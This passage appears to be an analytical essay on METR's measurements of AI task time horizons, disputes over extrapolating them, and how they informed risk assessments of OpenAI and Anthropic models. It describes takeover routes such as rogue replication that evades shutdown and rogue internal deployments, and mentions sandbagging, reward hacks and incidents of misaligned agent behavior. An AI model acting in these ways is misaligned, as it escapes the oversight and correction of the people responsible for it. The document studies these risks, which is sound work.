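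But Cotra had other reasons to change the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the suite's longest software tasks at least some of the time. Agents had also produced a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the specifications were unusually precise. By November, the best estimate for a public model was about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast and is less than half of the March guess, though the November estimate comes from a different suite.

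Some skeptics of extrapolation have also revised their views. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a combative post about people who justified short timelines with straight lines on graphs, was updated in 2026 with the note "It looks like I was wrong!"

### Exponential or faster

All of these forecasts depend on the shape of the curve beyond the last data point. METR says in its FAQ that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which would become infinite at a definite date. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so until growth slows, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

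The same difficulty applies to growth that is only slightly faster than exponential. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 109 days in one trend. In another, the first doubling takes 109 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After 327 days, the first trend has doubled three times and the second about 3.4 times, so their horizons differ by a factor of 1.3. METR's interval for one model is much wider than that, so a year of data can barely distinguish the two trends. After 981 days, the first horizon has grown 512-fold, but the second is more than 7,000 times the first and becomes infinite about 109 days later.

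Disagreement over this extra curvature accounts for much of the spread in forecasts. Kwa's example is the forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. One of the model's parameters sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling is, and changing it moves the arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating this parameter. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, makes the same point.

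Without data, people argue from what long tasks are like. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth must eventually outpace any exponential, because an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. Cotra describes how this could happen. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long project often has parts that different people could build at the same time. If agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably, a team of them might handle much longer projects by splitting them up. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Tom Cunningham of METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. If that is the right measure, the time one person needs would start to overstate the difficulty of long tasks, and METR's horizon could rise sharply without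 a matching jump in ability.

Greenblatt also expects growth to become faster than exponential, but not until late. He gave a 10 to 15% chance that this would halve his 170-day doubling time before the 80% horizon reached a month. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it about 35%. One of Greenblatt's reasons for his lower estimate was that a pure exponential was simpler and still fitted the data well.

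METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, made a more direct argument by examining whether AI was speeding up its own development. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), abilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The speedup in that summary is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and does not use human completion times.

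If each AI speeds up the research that produces the next one, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single speed-up does not establish compounding, though, because a one-time increase in the growth rate and the start of continued acceleration look alike at first, as they did after o3. METR's chart could not show which was happening, because its figures above 16 hours had stopped being reliable in May.

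### Training on similar tasks

The trend could also hold on METR's tasks but be misleading about everything else, since developers train models heavily on similar problems. Kwa accepts that this puts METR at a disadvantage. Any task with an automatic score can be used for training, so to avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do.

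Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated figures are conversions from the Epoch index, not METR's own measurements of these models, so they include any conversion error.

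A constant gap would be consistent with the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which puts internal research work a year and a half behind the benchmark at 109 days per doubling. METR's earlier comparison across fields also found very different levels but similar growth. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. A widening gap would mean a different slope. But four months is about as long as the period between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a growth rate measured over it deserves similar caution.

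Kwa and colleagues found a steeper trend when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to popular open-source programs. The doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the human time estimates explain the difference. Annotators estimated how long someone familiar with the code would need, which may understate a contractor's time, most of all on the easiest tasks. If so, weak models' horizons would be too short, and growth would look too fast.

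### Why a shared error leaves the slope alone

Another objection is that the vertical axis has no natural unit. Journalists have compared METR's trend to Moore's law, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that Moore's law describes a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. Their model doesn't include release dates, so it does not build in exponential growth. Still, defining the time horizon differently can drastically change its growth rate.

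*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human contractors. That measure doubled every 1.9 months over a period when METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. The slopes of the two success curves can explain the difference. If the human curve has slope c and the model's curve has a steeper slope b, their crossing point moves b/(b − c) times as fast as the model's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale. A human slope about 72% as steep as the model's is enough to produce the 1.9-month doubling time. The result also depends on contractors whose pay encouraged them to give up early on long tasks, so it is a poor guide to when AI will match people.

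Changing the unit has less effect on the finding that growth sped up. METR's horizons closely track an ability score that Nguyen and Fithian estimated without using human completion times, even though difficulty barely changes with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. A recent bend in METR's trend line should therefore appear in the ability scores too.

Errors in the human times are easier to analyze. An error shared by all the tasks multiplies every horizon by the same factor k, which on the logarithmic scale adds the same constant to every point:

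log₂(k·h) = log₂ k + log₂ h

The line moves up by log₂ k, and the doubling time D stays the same. This is why doubling times changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, while the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3.

Such an error does change the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take about eight months on the long-run trend and a little over four on the 109-day trend. The reanalysis of METR's trajectories claims that 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's method ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Its author calls this "just a level-shift" that affects timelines by no more than about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about a year at 109 days each but nearly two years at 207.

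Errors in METR's task length estimates change the slope of the trend only if they differ between short and long tasks, and even then the effect over the full record is limited. Kwa notes that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so if METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two and the shortest not at all, the doubling time would be off by well under a tenth.

Recent growth covers far fewer doublings. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 56 to 289 minutes in nine months, or 2.4 doublings at 115 days each. If Claude Opus 4.5's estimate were double the true value because METR had overestimated how long the long tasks take people, only 1.4 doublings would remain, at about 200 days each, erasing the acceleration over those months. Kwa credits Cunningham with this concern, which arises because people have completed few of the long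 tasks under timed conditions. METR's correction of its curve fits in March 2026 showed that such uneven errors occur, since it changed recent horizons more than older ones. Errors of this size would not overturn the seven-month trend. They would affect the evidence that growth sped up in 2024 somewhat less than the evidence from late 2025, because the 2024 evidence depends more on tasks of an hour or two, and METR has timed people on most tasks shorter than a working day.

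## From a time horizon to a judgement of risk

In 2025 METR concluded that GPT-5 and its near successors were unlikely to give AI systems the means to take control from people, and it reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The time horizon was the main measurement behind both conclusions. But a horizon of two or three hours does not show how dangerous a model is until someone specifies what a model would need to be able to do to be dangerous.

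### The argument of 2025

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considers two developments that would make an AI takeover much more plausible. One is the automation of AI research, which METR defines as AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off explosive growth in AI abilities. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems keep themselves running and evade attempts to shut them down. METR thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low if AI can do neither, though there may be other routes to a takeover.

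Either could begin before a model's release, since a company can use a new model in its own research for months. METR therefore tried to limit what OpenAI might develop over the following six months, as well as judging the model it had tested. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is on the existing trend in time horizons.
2. If the trend holds, OpenAI's models will have 50% horizons below 20 hours for the next six months.
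3. Models rarely do as well in real work as on benchmarks, so 20 hours is also a rough upper limit on their practical ability.
4. Automating AI research or replicating without human control would take more ability than that.
5. The risk from these two routes is therefore very low for six months, unless the trend breaks.

The GPT-5 argument was similar but had no dated projection. According to OpenAI's system card, METR worked on the evaluation for three weeks and tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up researchers tenfold, replicate outside human control, sabotage AI development, or strategically mislead researchers about its abilities. METR thought these conclusions held "with some margin", enough to allow for another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

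METR also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved, and was confident that these failures were due to the model's limitations rather than problems with the tasks. An argument for low risk depends on such failures, because successes cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

METR later conceded that a margin defined by ability is somewhat circular, because it amounts to saying that the next model will be safe if it isn't much better. It therefore measured the margin in calendar time for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted some margin for a practical reason: if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access, because the same risks apply to internal use and theft of the model.

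### The six-month projection

To turn the trend into an upper limit, METR used the same kind of bootstrap as for its confidence intervals:

1. It resampled its data many times. Each sample gave both a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Estimating the two jointly keeps any connection between their errors.
2. In each sample, it extended the horizon forward at that sample's growth rate. It started the clock 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had similarly capable models in internal use before the release.
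3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

This extrapolation gave a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating its data would give horizons below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its working limit.

The early start lengthens the projected horizon by only about 40%, given 60 extra days of growth and a doubling time of four months. METR chose the 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit, but outsiders cannot check that information.

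The projected figure is about five times the model's measured horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. Even with the early start, the horizon would have to double about every three months to reach that figure from the point estimate. Doubling every five or six months would be enough from the top of the model's confidence interval, 5 hours and 50 minutes. The bound therefore allows for fast growth or for a serious underestimate of the current model's horizon, but not for the worst case of both.

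The percentile also covers only the uncertainty in this calculation, which assumes that growth continues at a rate consistent with past data. METR pointed out that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months, so the trend might prove less informative than it hoped.

### Why 20 hours seemed low enough

METR described what a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail to do and judged that such a model would pose neither danger, but it did not name a horizon at which either would begin. This part of the argument depends least on measurement.

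A model within the limit would probably fail more than half the time at projects that take an expert programmer over 20 hours. METR's examples include rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it and writing an efficient program that perfectly plays ultimate tic-tac-toe, a more complicated version of tic-tac-toe. METR had very few tasks of that length. Of its five examples, two were entirely hypothetical and three were at different stages of development.

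METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or about five hours at the limit. Agents would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

METR also argued that the time people spend checking AI's work limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose an AI writes code instantly, but reviewing, correcting and understanding it takes a person 15% as long as writing it would have. The person then works at most 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15). METR thought detailed review took more than 10% of the writing time in at least some areas, so a tenfold speedup would require agents to do nearly all the engineering with little oversight. It did not expect that from agents that still failed many day-long tasks.

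Rogue replication would require a different kind of reliability. An AI system would have to run operations much more complex than those in METR's tasks while fraud investigators and law enforcement tried to find it. METR considered this very unlikely within the six months.

### Test results as an upper limit on real ability

The argument would fail if models were better at real work than at METR's tasks, but METR had several reasons to expect them to be worse. Its 2025 paper had found lower success rates on messier tasks. METR also reports on its page of estimates that, in later work, performance dropped substantially when it judged results holistically instead of relying on automatic scoring, which can pass code that is unfit for use.

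Experience outside the benchmarks supported the same conclusion. Agents that solved many hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools gave them little or no productivity benefit, even on short tasks, although the best models already had 50% horizons of about an hour.

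The trial is good evidence that a time horizon doesn't translate directly into time saved, but weaker evidence about what research agents would do for an AI company a year later. The developers in the trial were experienced, whereas METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people new to the code, who can need many times as long as its maintainers. An AI might match a newcomer and still be of little help to an expert. The tools were also more than half a year old when METR used the result to judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

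#### What later work found

Later evidence has mostly confirmed that models do worse on real work. In its November 2026 update, METR found them weak on tasks that call for judgment, and OpenAI reported lower success on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Naam compares internal company data with an extrapolation of METR's chart that gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios are uncertain, partly because the extrapolation starts from a different index and partly because some internal tasks may be impossible. But even a much smaller difference would support METR's assumption about ability.

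The assumption gives less reassurance about the speed of research. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, found that progress there had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for that to happen:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
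- Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the required speedup might be about ten times.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence, since earlier METR research found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such questions. But a tenfold speedup is also METR's threshold for research automation. If the estimate is right, Anthropic reached roughly that level within a year of METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

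This doesn't contradict the six-month conclusion, which was about OpenAI and covered a period ending in the spring, but it weakens the reasoning that linked low scores in realistic settings to slow research. A company may speed up a great deal even though its models fail at many real tasks on their own, because people can supply the judgment that agents lack while the agents do most of the remaining work. Unless Cotra's estimate is too high, it also suggests that researchers now spend less time reviewing AI's work than METR had assumed.

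### What the numbers cannot test

The projection holds only if the trend continues, and METR hoped to work with developers to detect any break early. The faster progress at Anthropic apparently began around October 2025, a month before METR published its projection. That was at a different company and on a different measure, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to see a break as it happens. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

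METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify. OpenAI said that the measured abilities were consistent with the growth in effective training compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. It also said that it wasn't relying on the model for critical safety work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. Much of METR's argument depends on these statements, because a two-week test can't show what a company knows about its training methods or how it uses a model internally.

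The argument further assumes that the model did not deliberately underperform, which test scores alone cannot establish.

### Checking the projection

By April 2026 METR had measured three newer OpenAI models, which can be used to test the projected horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes. It added GPT-5.2 to its chart on February 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex on February 20, both with a 50% horizon of about six and a half hours. GPT-5.4 followed on April 10, at about 5.7 hours under METR's usual scoring or 13 hours with successful reward hacks counted. Only the 13-hour figure is close to the projection, and the others are less than half of it.

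The comparison mixes two suites, because METR made the projection with TH1 and measured the newer models on TH1.1. Horizons on TH1.1, the larger suite, were 55% longer for GPT-5 and 11% longer for Claude Opus 4.5. Scaling the projection to TH1.1 raises the bound to about 21 hours using GPT-5's factor, or 15 hours using Claude Opus 4.5's. This correction makes the result look better for METR, and even the lenient figure for GPT-5.4 stays below the bound.

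METR's assumption about reliability turned out to be cautious. The 80% horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex was 47 minutes, about an eighth of its 50% horizon, while METR had expected about a quarter. Part of this difference may come from the shape of METR's curve, which tends to give recent models low 80% horizons. The result still suggests that OpenAI's models were no more dependable on long tasks than METR had assumed.

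An important limitation of the test is that the bound should also cover whatever models OpenAI was using internally in April, and nobody outside the company can say whether those included GPT-5.6 Sol. METR started counting early to allow for unreleased models. Sol might have been one of them, since METR published its results on June 26, and 60 days earlier was late April. Sol's horizon of about 11.3 hours, which METR did not consider robust, is also within the bound.

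One successful projection is also only modest evidence for the method, because a limit set at the 97.5th percentile should hold nearly every time, even if the central forecast is poor. The results do make it unlikely that the horizons of OpenAI's released models grew far faster than METR had allowed for.

Anthropic's models came much closer to the limit. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February, was above the figure projected for OpenAI in April, though the corrected estimate was below it. Claude Mythos Preview probably exceeded that figure in May. The projection used OpenAI's growth rate and was not meant to cover Anthropic. As a limit for the whole industry, it would have left very little margin within six months.

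### The horizon in METR's assessments of 2026

METR's risk assessments changed as time horizons became harder to measure. In 2025, METR produced the main evidence itself and asked the developer to confirm its assumptions. In 2026, it increasingly reviewed developers' own evidence, and time horizons played a smaller part in the assessments.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

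METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own evaluations had since indicated that the model could not do research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. METR's best-known result for this model, a horizon of about 12 hours, was below the 20 hours that METR had considered safe for OpenAI's models, so the two judgments are consistent.

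METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mostly had not covered this danger. Months earlier, METR had called rogue replication very unlikely, but that would require an agent to survive in the outside world, while an agent inside a company already has computers to run on.

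Time horizons are only part of such an assessment, because the risk also depends on what the agents are inclined to do and how well the company monitors them. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary, lists a horizon of two days or more alongside 44 documented incidents of misaligned behavior and the rate at which monitors caught agents in artificial scenarios. METR considers TH1.1 unreliable above 16 hours, or two eight-hour days, so the figure is probably a minimum.

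An argument for low risk needs an upper limit on a model's time horizon, so a minimum is little use. METR could not set an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 in June either. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November could make it possible to set one again for public models, as long as the models keep failing some of the tasks.

METR's two publications on Anthropic of November 5, 2026, rely mostly on evidence other than time horizons. In its assessment, METR examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company, which is closer to the danger than task length is. Anthropic gave METR data on training runs, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts and interviews with staff. The main public measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz argues that the index scores of public models alone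 could still be read as steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that this reading fails once unreleased models are included.

The second publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy is that the company crosses its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. No particular time horizon would show whether a company had crossed that threshold.

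Outsiders can check much less of this than they could in 2025. METR publishes the data behind its horizons, so Nguyen and Fithian, among others, could recalculate them. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. Much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it.
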